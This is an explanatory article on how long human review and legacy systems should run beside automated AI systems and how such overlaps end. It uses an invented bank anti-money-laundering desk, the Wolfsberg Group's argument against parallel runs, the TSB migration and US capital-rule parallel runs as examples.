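# How long human review should run beside automated AI systems, and how it ends

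## What it means to keep human review beside an automated system

When an organisation hands a task to an automated system, it often keeps people on the same task for a time, either doing the work as before or checking the system's output. An overlap is any period in which human review, or some other older control, continues beside the automated system. Banks run overlaps when they change their software for detecting money laundering, and hospitals run them before doctors rely on a new diagnostic model. An overlap takes staff time, so the organisation eventually has to ask whether to end it.

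For example, a bank might use an AI system to investigate the alerts its monitoring software raises when a payment looks like possible money laundering. The AI system closes 200 alerts a day as harmless and writes a reason for each. Before any closure becomes final, an analyst opens the alert, reads the reason, and either confirms the closure or reopens the alert for a full investigation. If she and the AI system both miss something, the bank files no suspicious activity report (the report a bank sends to the authorities when it suspects financial crime) and the customer carries on as before.

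The desk is invented, but it closely resembles real systems. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) describes a product from FIS, a supplier of banking software, that gathers the evidence on an alert and recommends an outcome; no case closes until an analyst explicitly confirms it. The desk's volume is realistic too. PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, an interview with a co-founder of the compliance-software vendor Flagright, puts a team's possible workload at roughly 1,000 alerts a week, or 200 per working day. The co-founder estimates that AI preparation cuts the average investigation from about five minutes to perhaps one. If this vendor's estimate is right, a single analyst could get through a day's 200 alerts in a little over three hours instead of almost 17.

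### The forms an overlap can take

The bank could have set up its desk in several other ways, which two terms help to tell apart. The legacy system is the system or procedure that the organisation means to replace, which may be people working by hand. Cutover is the moment when the new system's output starts to take effect in place of the legacy system's.

| Arrangement | Whose output takes effect | Can the reviewer stop an error before it does harm? | What the comparison can teach |
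|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run: old and new systems process the same real cases, and staff compare the results | Usually the legacy system's, until cutover | Yes, for the new system's errors, while the legacy output stays official | Where the two systems differ, case by case |
| Shadow mode: the new system processes live cases, but its output only goes into a log | The existing process's | The new system's errors cannot do harm, so there is nothing to stop | How the new system performs on live cases |
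| Independent double review: a person and the AI system judge each case without seeing each other's answer | The shared answer, or a further reviewer's if they differ | Yes, where the two disagree | How often they differ when neither has influenced the other |
| Review after seeing the AI's answer | The person's final decision | Yes, if she notices the error | How often she overrules the system |
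| Sampling review: a person checks a chosen fraction of cases | The AI system's, for every case outside the sample | Only inside the sample, and only if the check comes before the action | How often the system errs, if the sample is random |
| Immediate cutover: the new system takes over on a set date with no overlap | The AI system's | No | Nothing, since there is no second output |

Parallel runs and shadow mode overlap. In a parallel run both systems do the whole job, so the organisation has to choose which output is official. It normally chooses the legacy system's, although a cautious organisation can also switch to the new system first and keep the old one running in the background. Shadow mode is stricter. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020), a software practitioner's post, describes a new system that does all its work on a live case, logs its decision, and then returns a default value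 as if it had been switched off. With an AI system in shadow mode, analysts would investigate alerts as they did before, without knowing which ones it would have closed.

Hospitals call the same thing a silent trial, and *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists "shadow evaluation" as one of its synonyms. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicts obstructed kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when it was run on live patients. An AUC of 1 means that a model ranks every case correctly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. The researchers traced the fall to differences in the patients' ages, which kidney was affected and the format of the images. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. Clinicians never saw the predictions during the trial, so the faulty version did not affect anyone's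 treatment.

Hiding the AI system's output also keeps it from influencing the human reviewers. In the hospital evaluation reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the system's findings, which ruled out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. But hiding the output also limits what can be learned. *DEPLOYR*, which presents a framework for connecting models to hospital records, treats silent running as a way to check data links and live performance, and says that the effect of using a model needs a separate study. A shadow log at the bank would list the alerts that the AI system would have closed, but it could not show how analysts behave once they see its answers.

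In independent double review, the first reviewer doesn't see the AI system's judgement, but both judgements count. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared a version of this design with the common one in which the AI system advises a person who then decides. In their version, a second person broke the tie when the first person and the AI system disagreed, which happened in about a third of cases. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos, the independent design was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the advice design.

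The independent design did better overall because the AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time. When the AI system was wrong, the independent design did about 12 points worse than the advisory one, and a bank should care more about that result than about the average. In disagreements where the AI system was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice kept their own correct judgement 80 per cent of the time. People and AI systems apparently get some of the same cases wrong, so their mistakes are related even when they judge separately.

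Neither figure applies directly to the analyst's work. Berger and colleagues recombined decisions from earlier experiments, so nobody routinely worked under the independent design. In some of those experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so the 80 per cent partly describes people who had already committed to an answer. The analyst reads the AI system's reason first and never records what she would have thought without it.

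A bank could change that without hiring someone to break ties. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a screen that hides the AI output until the professional has entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. According to the paper, it is an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance on the machine or just makes professionals more committed to a wrong first guess.

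In sampling review, people check fewer decisions so that they can spend longer on each. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, suggests this approach in its advice on parallel testing. It recommends considering a very thorough check of a limited set of transactions, especially those from critical processes, instead of a weaker check of all of them. An analyst who looked at 20 of 200 closures a day could spend ten times as long on each as one who looked at them all, but the other 180 would take effect unread.

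Immediate cutover is the cheapest arrangement, because the organisation never pays for two systems at once or has to make them work together. It then learns of errors through audits, complaints or a call from the police. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a firm has cut over completely. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) describes an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in a series of actions) that investigates an alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling, a British bank, has not disclosed how much of that work people review. A bank can also mix arrangements. The Flagright co-founder describes AI agents that close low-risk alerts on their own and prepare the rest for analysts.

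### Protection and evidence

Human review beside an automated system can serve as protection, by catching errors now, and as evidence of whether the review is still needed. The two can look the same from the outside. *Shadow mode deployments* describes a similar confusion in software teams, which say "experiment" when they mean a staged rollout. Experiments and staged rollouts both send part of the live traffic to a new version, but their purposes differ: "safely scale up vs. compare and decide". A bank that wants both protection and evidence from the same analyst has a design problem.

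If the review is meant for protection, she should see every closure before it becomes final, or at least every closure where a mistake would be serious. She should have all available help, including the AI system's reasoning and links to the underlying records, since nobody is testing her. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers, likewise emphasises prioritising preventive controls, which stop errors before they take effect.

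To gather evidence, the bank should pick closures at random and show the analyst each alert without the AI system's answer. It should record her verdict and pass disagreements to someone who can establish which answer was right. All of this can happen after the closure becomes final. A check a month later measures the error rate (the share of cases the system gets wrong) just as well, and perhaps better, because by then the bank has seen more of what the customer did.

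That last step, finding out who was right, is easy to skip. The logs show only that two judgements differ, not which one is correct. ezrules' *Shadow Deployment*, the documentation for a rules engine, lists the absence of ground-truth labels (a record of the correct answers) among the limits of shadow results. EDUCAUSE warns against assuming that the new system is wrong, and the old process can be at fault. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) compared language models with people sorting papers for literature reviews, and the models flagged studies that human errors might otherwise have lost.

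A high rate of agreement between a human reviewer and an AI system doesn't prove that the system works. The Paypers, citing 2023 research by Datos Insights, puts the industry's false-positive rate at 90 to 95 per cent, meaning that nearly all alerts turn out to be harmless. A system that closed every alert without examining it would therefore be right at least nine times in ten. A bank that found 95 per cent agreement between its analyst and its AI system would learn very little from that figure about how the system handles the harmful cases it is meant to catch.

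A design that suits one purpose tends to serve the other badly. Blind checks on a random 20 closures miss any errors in the other 180. An analyst who concentrates on the riskiest closures stops more errors, but the error rate she finds there is a poor guide to the rest. The current desk, where she checks every closure and can see every answer, offers decent protection, but nobody can interpret its log. If she correctly reverses two closures a day, the AI system may be making two errors and she notices both, or it may be making ten and she notices a fifth. The log reflects the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices, so the bank has to measure one of the two separately to work out the other.

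Evidence-gathering and protection also end differently. Evidence-gathering is complete once it has answered its question, and the bank can define that point beforehand with an exit criterion, a written condition that ends the overlap when it is met. The answer may be that the check is still needed. Protection has no such end point. It stays worthwhile as long as the errors it stops would cost more than the checking does, and that can change because the AI system improves or because a cheaper control starts to catch the same errors. A bank that sets an end date for gathering evidence and ends protection on the same date has assumed the evidence will show that the check is no longer needed.

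### Why ending is a separate decision

The bank can easily justify starting human review alongside the new system, because it does not yet know how often the system errs and the analysts are already in place. The passage of time alone does not justify ending the review; somebody has to claim that the remaining errors are tolerable and take responsibility by name for that judgment.

Official guidance can leave the people in charge of a system to work out how long a parallel run should last. *Promotion to Production*, a standard from the US state of Georgia's technology agency, the Georgia Technology Authority, advises running a new system in parallel with the old one "for a while", where appropriate, and comparing behaviour and results. Research gives limited help. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies on medical AI in use, found repeated calls for clear ownership and for rules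 on decommissioning, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. Those findings concern retiring models, but a hospital with no routine for retiring a model probably has none for retiring the checks on it.

A bank may also decide to make human review permanent. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, a news-agency report on research by the consultancy McKinsey, describes AI agents that collect and analyse evidence on alerts while people remain responsible for the decisions. "All judgments remain with our team," Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer told McKinsey. A bank can defend this lasting division of labour, but it still needs to know whether its reviewers catch anything, and it should not describe the arrangement to its staff or its supervisor as a transition.

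Where the overlap is meant to end, the bank can get the ending wrong by stopping too early or by never stopping. If it stops too early, the AI system's errors continue, and the bank loses both the analyst who caught them and its measure of how often they occur. The log of reversals falls to zero on the day the analyst leaves, just as it would if the system had become perfect, and the bank may not find out which has happened until an investigator asks about a customer whose alert the system closed.

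If the bank never stops the review, it keeps paying for 200 checks a day after they no longer find anything that matters. The checks also take the analyst's time away from the alerts that the AI system could not close, which are likely to be harder. Her managers may count her review as a safeguard without knowing whether it still works. Keeping a review too long is much harder to notice than a missed case, which involves a specific customer, a date and a manager who approved the change. This is one reason reviews that began as temporary tend to continue.

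## How banks run old and new monitoring side by side, and the case against it

The alerts at the invented desk come from a separate monitoring system. Such systems have traditionally followed fixed rules. One rule might raise an alert when a customer pays in more than a set amount of cash in a week, and another when money arrives from abroad and leaves again the next day. Some banks are replacing these rules with machine-learning models, which learn from past cases to recognise suspicious behaviour.

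Nobody can know in advance which suspicious activity such a model will miss, so the traditional precaution is a parallel run of a few months. But in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025), the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, calls the parallel run "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment" and recommends tests on historical data instead. Whether that advice is sound depends on what a bank can learn from a parallel run.

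### A parallel run, step by step

Suppose a bank with 100,000 customers runs a new model beside its old rules for three months. The rules stay official, so analysts investigate the rules' alerts and file suspicious activity reports as before. A project team studies the model's results for the same customers.

Both systems should receive the same payments, so the team first compares the number and total value of payments that reached each one every night. If the rules received 412,000 payments and the model 409,000, the team looks for the missing 3,000 before it compares any alerts. The model will probably also use information that the rules don't, such as the customer's occupation. The team needs a record of this, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model found something because its analysis is better or because it had more data. The team also freezes the old rules for the three months,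 because a change such as raising a cash threshold in the second month would alter the number of alerts for reasons unrelated to the model.

Next, the team has to decide when two alerts are about the same thing. The rules might raise three alerts on one customer in a month, one for each of three payments, while the model raises a single alert on the customer's overall behaviour. The team therefore counts customer-months, so a customer counts at most once a month for each system, however many alerts that system raises. Month boundaries can create false differences. If a rule raises an alert on 30 January and the model flags the same payments on 2 February, the team records a miss by the model in January and a miss by the rules in February. Matching alerts that fall within a few days of each other across the boundary removes most of these differences, but if the window is too wide, the team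 starts matching a rule's alert about cash with the model's alert about an unrelated transfer.

The team then puts each remaining difference into one of four classes:

- **Data fault:** one of the systems never received the information, or received it in a damaged form.
- **Intended change:** the bank designed the model not to raise this alert. A payroll company, for instance, might break one of the old rules every month with large payments that are entirely normal for it.
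- **Missed suspicion:** the rules caught a suspicious case and the model did not.
- **New find:** the model caught a suspicious case and the rules did not.

When the rules raise an alert and the model doesn't, the log doesn't show whether the change was intended or the model missed something suspicious. Only an investigation can tell. Analysts already have to investigate the old system's alerts because those are official, so the extra work comes from alerts that only the model raised. The bank can't wait until the run ends to investigate these, because once it has seen a payment that looks like money laundering, it has to deal with it. A second analyst repeats a sample of the investigations without seeing the first verdict or which system raised the alert, to guard against analysts trusting the familiar system more than the new one.

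After three months, the bank has 300,000 customer-months to sort.

| Which system raised an alert | Customer-months | Suspicious after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 90 |
| Old rules only | 1,600 | 30 |
| New model only | 200 | 45 |
| Neither | 297,800 | Not investigated |

The bank can calculate two standard measures for each system from the table. One is precision, the share of a system's alerts that turn out to be suspicious. The rules flagged 2,000 customer-months, of which 120 were suspicious, so their precision was 6 per cent. The model flagged 600, of which 135 were suspicious, so its precision was 22.5 per cent. It found more suspicious cases than the rules did, with less than a third of the alerts.

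Recall is the share of all suspicious cases that a system finds. Together the two systems found 165 cases, of which the rules caught 120 (73 per cent) and the model caught 135 (82 per cent). The Wolfsberg Group defines recall in terms of all *known* suspicious activity. The word "known" matters because the bank doesn't know how many suspicious cases are among the 297,800 customer-months that neither system flagged.

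### What each group of alerts can show

The 400 customer-months that both systems flagged show that the model kept three-quarters of the suspicious cases the rules had found, but they are weak evidence that either system is right. If the model learned from the bank's past investigations, it learned mostly from customers the old rules had picked out, so some of the agreement comes from that training.

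The 1,600 that only the rules flagged matter most for ending the run. Analysts found 1,570 of them harmless, so the bank could save the work of reviewing them. The other 30 were suspicious, and the bank would have missed them if it had already switched the rules off. Suppose the team finds that the model missed 12 of these because data on cash deposits from a few branches arrived after its nightly run had finished. The bank can repair that data fault, and if the model then flags all 12, its recall on the known cases rises from 82 to 89 per cent. The remaining 18 are failures of the model itself. The bank can't judge how much they matter from their number alone, since they could be 18 weak reports that no investigator would ever open or they could include a trafficking network.

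Of the 200 that only the model flagged, 45 are new finds, and these are the best argument for replacing the rules. They are also written evidence that the bank's approved control was missing suspicious customers, which puts the bank in an awkward position. The 45 may overstate what the model will find in future, because in its first months a new model can pick up a one-time backlog of behaviour that has gone on for years.

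The 297,800 that neither system flagged are much harder to judge. Banks usually examine the edge of this group with below-the-line testing, which means temporarily lowering an alert threshold and reviewing the extra alerts. If the model raises an alert at a score of 80, the team might review customers who scored between 70 and 80. Suppose there are 2,000 such customer-months that neither system flagged, and analysts find five suspicious cases in a random 500 of them. The whole band then probably contains about 20. Adding these to the 165 known cases lowers the model's recall from 82 to 73 per cent and the rules' recall from 73 to 65 per cent.

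Below-the-line testing covers only the customers whom the model almost flagged. It leaves out the 295,800 customer-months that scored lower. If one in a thousand of these were suspicious, the bank would be missing another 296 cases and the model's true recall would be about 28 per cent. At that rate, an analyst could read several hundred of these files and find nothing.

The true number of suspicious cases is unknown, but it is the same for both systems, so the model's recall is 135/120, or 1.125, times that of the rules whatever the number is. A parallel run can therefore show that the new system finds an eighth more suspicious cases than the old one, but not whether either system finds most of the money laundering at the bank or very little of it.

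### Ending the run

The bank should write its exit criteria before the run starts. For this run, it might require 20 consecutive working days on which both systems received the same payments, and a written explanation of every suspicion that only the rules caught. For each kind of suspicion that the model still misses, the bank would have to name another control that catches it or an executive who accepts the loss. The late cash deposits would restart the 20-day count.

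Several teams then review the result before anyone signs. According to the Wolfsberg Group, the model risk management team, which tests and approves the bank's quantitative models, usually examines the method, data and thresholds. An assurance team checks the controls against the bank's policies, and internal audit looks at the governance of the whole arrangement. The Wolfsberg Group complains that these reviews overlap and sometimes produce contradictory recommendations, so that a model for a new risk takes months to introduce instead of weeks. Some of the time a bank spends running both systems may therefore be spent waiting for approval, when the comparison is no longer producing new information.

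After cutover, the bank must be able to return to the old rules if the model fails. It must keep sending them data for as long as it might need them, because a rule about 30 days of cash deposits doesn't work without the last 30 days of deposits. It also needs staff who can operate the old system. A bank that buys its model from a supplier needs a fallback in any case. The *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other US banking agencies, stresses contingency plans in case a supplier's model becomes unavailable or unreliable.

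Retiring the old system is a further step with its own date. The bank stops the data feeds and archives the old rules and alerts so that it can explain years later why it did or did not investigate a particular customer. If nobody sets that date, the bank can keep paying for the old system as a fallback long after it has dropped any plan to return to it.

### The Wolfsberg Group's case against the run

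The Wolfsberg Group (2025) says its statement of 27 August draws on its member banks' experience of changing systems. It argues that a new monitoring system doesn't have to catch everything, because banks now have other ways to find suspicious activity. When they installed their first automated systems, they had almost no others. Since then, they have hired data specialists who search for particular kinds of crime, built up teams of experienced investigators and trained branch staff to report what they notice. The group would judge a new system by how well it covers serious crimes that no other control addresses and by the quality of the reports it leads to, as well as by precision and recall.

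If the new system has a different job, the old system's alerts are a poor standard for judging it. Suppose the invented bank's exit criterion had required the model to reproduce 95 per cent of the old alerts. The model reproduced 400 out of 2,000, or 20 per cent, so it would have failed, although it found more suspicious cases and raised far fewer false alarms. Running both systems for longer would not help, because the bank built the model to differ from the rules. A bank with such a criterion has to keep both systems indefinitely or make the new one worse.

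The group would replace the parallel run with a test on past transactions, judged by the new criteria. A bank can put a year of payments through a model without waiting a year, and can repeat the test every time it changes the model. It may also already know what happened to some of the customers involved, which it can't know for last week's alerts.

Historical data have a serious weakness, however, as the table also shows. A bank's records contain verdicts only on the customers it investigated, mostly those the old rules had flagged. Suppose the invented bank had tested its model afterwards on the same three months, using only the reports that the rules had produced. The model would have found 90 of 120 suspicious cases, a recall of 75 per cent, and the rules would have scored 100 per cent. The 45 cases that only the model found would have counted as false alarms or not been counted at all.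 A historical test used this way rewards the model for copying the old system, which the Wolfsberg Group wants to avoid.

The group's solution is to have experts rate the quality of a sample of the alerts that only the new system raises. That should work, but a historical test then doesn't save the bank all the work of comparing the systems, because somebody still has to investigate the differences.

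The Wolfsberg Group accepts several comparisons between old and new systems. If a bank already rates its suspicious activity reports for quality, the group says it should check the quality of those that the old system led to and the new one would miss. If the bank believes another control would catch those cases, it should confirm this before switching over completely. It may also find that some behaviour no longer looks suspicious once the model has more information about the customer. The invented bank would therefore review its 18 remaining misses one by one. The group objects to making the bank run both systems live to find these misses, and to treating every difference as a defect.

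The group recommends a hybrid system that keeps some rules for well-defined risks. Some models in it learn from past investigations, and others look for unusual patterns without past examples. The invented bank might find that 10 of its 18 misses involve one simple pattern of cash deposits. It could then move the rule that catches this pattern to the new platform permanently and retire the rest of the old system.

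The group also distinguishes model risk, the risk that a model's errors will harm the bank, from financial crime risk, the risk that criminals will use the bank. It argues that delaying an imperfect model reduces the first but may increase the second. The model can therefore be worth running if it finds crime that the bank would otherwise have missed.

This is a good argument for switching new models on quickly, but a much weaker one for switching old systems off. At the invented bank, analysts investigate the model's alerts during the run, so the bank already benefits from the 45 new finds. Prolonging the run costs money but doesn't cause the bank to miss more crime. The argument would apply fully to a bank that kept its model in shadow mode and ignored everything it found until cutover.

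The cost of continuing also depends on what the bank counts. Each quarter, the rules would produce nearly 1,600 alerts that the model does not raise, including 18 suspicions. The Flagright co-founder gave an average of five minutes for an investigation without AI help. At that rate, the alerts would take a little over 130 hours to investigate, or about seven hours of an analyst's time for each suspicion. Many supervisors would consider that time well spent if the suspicions were serious. The bank would also have to pay for the old system's licence, data feeds and maintenance staff, which for a large bank may cost more than the analysts do.

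The Wolfsberg Group represents banks, which pay these costs. Two American associations that also represent banks, the Clearing House Association and the Bank Policy Institute, made a similar request in October 2025. Their members include large US banks and foreign banks operating in the US. They told the US Treasury that regulators should not require banks to keep legacy systems "without clear and reasonable phase-out periods". They also wanted the authorities to withdraw their guidance on model risk management, which they said stifles innovation.

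The associations asked for a phase-out period with a known end, which is still an overlap, so their request is more modest than the Wolfsberg Group's argument. All three bodies have an interest in spending less on duplicate systems, while much of the harm from missed money laundering falls on people outside the bank. They may still be right, and their members know firsthand what a parallel run involves. But their claims about what banks can safely give up need evidence, and the Wolfsberg statement offers reasoning and general experience without results from any particular bank's transition.

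### Faults that appear only in live operation

A parallel run is useful because it tests the new system under real conditions. A historical test uses data that somebody has already collected, cleaned and put in order. It would probably have missed the invented bank's late cash deposits, because they would have arrived by the time anyone assembled the data. Researchers likewise found the faults in the hospital model for obstructed kidneys only when they ran it on live patients.

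The Wolfsberg Group links parallel runs to strong concern about execution risk, the danger that changing systems will itself go wrong. Banks have reason for that concern. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, to a platform built for it by SABIS, a subsidiary of TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell. The PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls the move "a predominantly single migration event". The main migration took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, according to the FCA (2022), Britain's financial conduct regulator.

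An independent review found that TSB's internet and mobile services were "unstable and almost unusable" in the following days, Computer Weekly reports. The news report *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown* says that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, and puts the cost to TSB at £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses.

The law firm Slaughter and May (2019) carried out the review, which TSB published that November. Much of the trouble came from the way SABIS configured two data centres. Tech Monitor quotes the review's finding that TSB could not have discovered these faults before the launch, because the performance tests covered only one centre. The other was reserved for live use, so nobody tested the two working together under a full load. When the internet banking service missed its performance target, the bank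 lowered the target. An exit criterion gives little protection if the people who want to finish can change it after a bad result.

TSB's former chief executive, Paul Pester, told the BBC that SABIS had kept the decision to test only one centre from him and the rest of the board. If so, the people who approved the launch did not know how little the tests had covered.

TSB's migration is imperfect evidence for parallel runs, though it is often cited as an example of the dangers of changing everything at once. Complete tests of both data centres might have found the faults without involving live customers. A parallel run would have helped only if it had put the full load on both centres, which the tests did not do. TSB also didn't move everything in a single weekend. It pointed out in its reply to the review that it had moved cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app in earlier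 stages, but those stages did not prepare the platform for the final one.

A core banking platform is also much harder to duplicate than a monitoring system. Two platforms that both accept payments have to agree on every customer's balance, whereas a second monitoring system only has to read a copy of the payments. That makes it cheaper and safer to run in the background, so the difficulty of a parallel run at TSB is weak evidence that one would be difficult in monitoring.

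But a failure in monitoring can go unnoticed, whereas TSB's customers noticed at once when they could not reach their accounts. If a monitoring system stops receiving payments from some branches, the money launderers who benefit will not report it. The only sign may be a fall in the number of alerts, which the bank hoped for when it bought the system.

This supports a narrower overlap than the traditional one. Historical tests, with experts examining the differences, can answer most questions about the model's judgement. Checking whether data arrive on time and whether the system copes with a busy day requires live operation, but not three months of duplicate investigations. A bank could run the model in shadow mode for several weeks and check every night that each feed is complete. The Wolfsberg Group tells banks to make sure the new system is technically stable and has reliable data, but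 it does not explain how they could establish this without running the system live for a while.

### What the US authorities have said

US authorities have encouraged banks to adopt new monitoring technology for years, but they have not said when a bank may turn off its old system. In December 2018 the federal banking agencies issued a joint statement with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the main US law against money laundering. The statement said that an unsuccessful pilot should not in itself lead to criticism from supervisors.

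The agencies also addressed the 45 new finds. If a bank tries an AI monitoring system and finds suspicious activity that its existing process missed, they will not automatically conclude that the existing process was deficient. This removes one reason to avoid a parallel run, since a bank might otherwise worry about collecting evidence against itself. The assurance is limited, because supervisors can still reach that conclusion after looking at the facts. It also covers only the start of an overlap, so a bank that wants to end one still has to worry about the 18 cases it will stop catching.

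In a statement issued in April 2021, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies said that supervisors do not expect banks to have "duplicative processes" for complying with the anti-money-laundering rules. The passage is about oversight and testing. For example, banks need not validate a model once for model risk purposes and then repeat the same work for the independent test of their compliance programme. The agencies do not mention parallel runs, so a bank that quoted the phrase in favour of retiring its old rules would be taking it out of context.

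Other parts of the 2021 statement weigh against the Wolfsberg Group's position. The agencies observed that most anti-money-laundering models favor coverage over efficiency, and that a bank may choose to accept more alerts to get wider coverage. The Wolfsberg Group would give up some coverage of weak suspicions to get better reports on serious ones. The statement left banks free to make either choice, and the agencies acknowledged that banks often lack information about what became of the suspicions they reported. The statement did not have the force of law, and new guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, superseded it in April 2026.

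In March 2026, the US Treasury summarised more than 220 responses to a public consultation in a report to Congress, *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets*. Several respondents wanted the Treasury to endorse existing frameworks for managing the risks of AI, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report explains that such an endorsement could allow banks to stop running rules-based systems beside machine-learning models, which would reduce their costs and the time they spend on investigations. It gives no figures for either saving and does not discuss what the rules-based systems might still be catching.

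The U.S. Treasury then adopted three recommendations on AI. It will bring financial institutions together to share what they have learned, issue guidance or statements of support for the use of AI, and work with the standards agency to see how the agency's framework could inform banks' use of AI. None of the three mentions parallel runs. The guidance could cover them, but the Treasury has not committed to the kind of phase-out period the bank associations requested.

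A larger reform is still pending. On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed fundamental changes to its requirements for financial institutions' anti-money-laundering programmes, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), says the proposal would encourage innovative work that demonstrates a programme's effectiveness, including the effective use of AI. Three banking agencies published matching proposals at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve followed in July with a plan to concentrate its supervision on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones.

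That change of emphasis could affect parallel runs more than the encouragement of AI does. A bank that expects criticism for any missed case has a strong reason to keep its old rules running, since each of the 18 remaining misses could become an examiner's finding. If supervisors instead ask whether the programme as a whole works, the bank can weigh those 18 misses against the 45 new finds and explain why it accepts the trade-off. It would still need some comparison between the systems to know about the 18.

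In late October 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster still described these rules as proposals. FinCEN intends its rule to take effect 12 months after it issues the final version, so on that timetable the new requirements could not apply before late October 2027.

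## What bank supervisors require of a parallel period

US authorities have not told banks how long to keep their old monitoring rules running beside a new model. They set a minimum by regulation in one other part of banking, the calculation of capital, where a bank must complete a parallel run of at least four consecutive calendar quarters and can end it only when its supervisor agrees. For most other models, supervisors in the US, Britain and Canada have published general principles and let each bank decide the length.

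### Four quarters and permission to leave

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors set a minimum for it as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Regulators choose the weights under the general rules, but under the "advanced approaches", which US regulators issued in December 2007, the largest banks estimate the risks with their own models. A bank needs less capital when its models make its loans look safer. This gives it a reason to favor such models, which is probably why the regulators did not let banks decide for themselves when their models were ready.

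In the *Interagency Statement* (2008), the Federal Reserve and three other agencies explained the procedure. The bank's board first approves a plan that compares the bank's systems with the rule, lists the gaps, and gives dates and a budget for closing them. The bank must normally send this plan to its supervisor at least 60 days before the parallel run starts. The plan is the only formal condition for starting, but the agencies advised banks to wait until they expected to comply for four quarters in a row.

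During the run, the bank calculates its capital ratios twice, once under the general rules and once with its models. The general rules remain binding for every regulatory purpose. Each quarter the bank sends its supervisor the ratios from its models in a confidential report.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are $600 billion under the general rules and $500 billion under its own models. If the minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is 8 per cent, the bank needs $48 billion of capital under the general rules and $40 billion under its models. Until it leaves the parallel run, it has to hold the $48 billion. A mistake in the models can't leave the bank short of capital during the run, and the bank has a strong financial reason to finish, because it could then hold $8 billion less.

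A quarter counts only if the bank meets the rule's requirements to its supervisor's satisfaction. The agencies expected the bank's systems to be working by then, with only minor adjustments left. If the bank falls short, the supervisor can refuse to count the quarter and can extend the run. The four quarters must be consecutive, so a bank that failed its third would presumably have to start counting again, although the agencies did not say so explicitly.

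The procedure does not require the models to reproduce the old ratio. The capital rule sets separate requirements for the new system, so it avoids the Wolfsberg Group's main objection to parallel runs.

The eCFR's *Qualification process*, the online text of the regulation for national banks as of June 2026, sets three conditions for ending the parallel period. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises those banks, must find that the bank meets all the requirements, that its parallel run was satisfactory, and that it has an adequate process for continuing to comply. The OCC then tells the bank when it must start using the new method. According to the Federal Register's *Regulatory capital rules*, a bank that qualifies must use the advanced approaches, so it can't stay with the old method alone even if the models produce a higher capital requirement.

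Supervision continues after the parallel period ends. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Ongoing qualification*, a bank must notify the Federal Reserve when it makes a significant change to its modelling assumptions, or any change to its systems that materially alters its risk-weighted assets for a type of exposure. The Federal Reserve notifies the bank in writing if it finds that the bank no longer meets the requirements.

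The agencies did not explain in the 2008 statement why they chose four quarters. A year includes four quarterly reports and one year-end, which is enough to show that a bank can produce its figures reliably and on time. A year is much less useful for checking whether the models are right. If a model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, the bank knows the full outcome at the end of the fourth quarter only for the estimates it made at the start. If the economy did well that year, the bank will also have seen few defaults. The run therefore mainly tests whether the bank can operate its models. The agencies relied on validation, a separate set of checks that the bank also had to pass, to assess the models' accuracy.

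### How long the first banks took

The rule took effect on 1 April 2008. Banks covered from the start had to plan to finish the parallel run by 1 April 2011, unless their supervisor extended the deadline. They would then enter three transitional periods, in which floors limited how far their capital requirements could fall.

None of the first banks to complete their parallel runs met that date. On 21 February 2014, the Federal Reserve and the OCC announced that eight bank holding companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, had completed theirs (Federal Reserve, *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework*, 2014). They were to use the new method from the second quarter of 2014, six years after the rule took effect and three years after the original target.

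The Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit Wells Fargo to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2015) records that Wells Fargo received permission to use the framework on 31 March 2015. Bank of America received approval almost seven and a half years after the rule took effect, according to *US Banking Agencies Approve Bank of America to Begin Using Advanced Approaches* (2015), a notice from the law firm A&O Shearman dated 3 September 2015.

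These intervals include the time banks spent preparing, so the runs themselves were shorter. The official announcements give no starting dates and show only that each run lasted at least a year. Some of the banks may also have come under the rule after 2008, which would have given them a later deadline.

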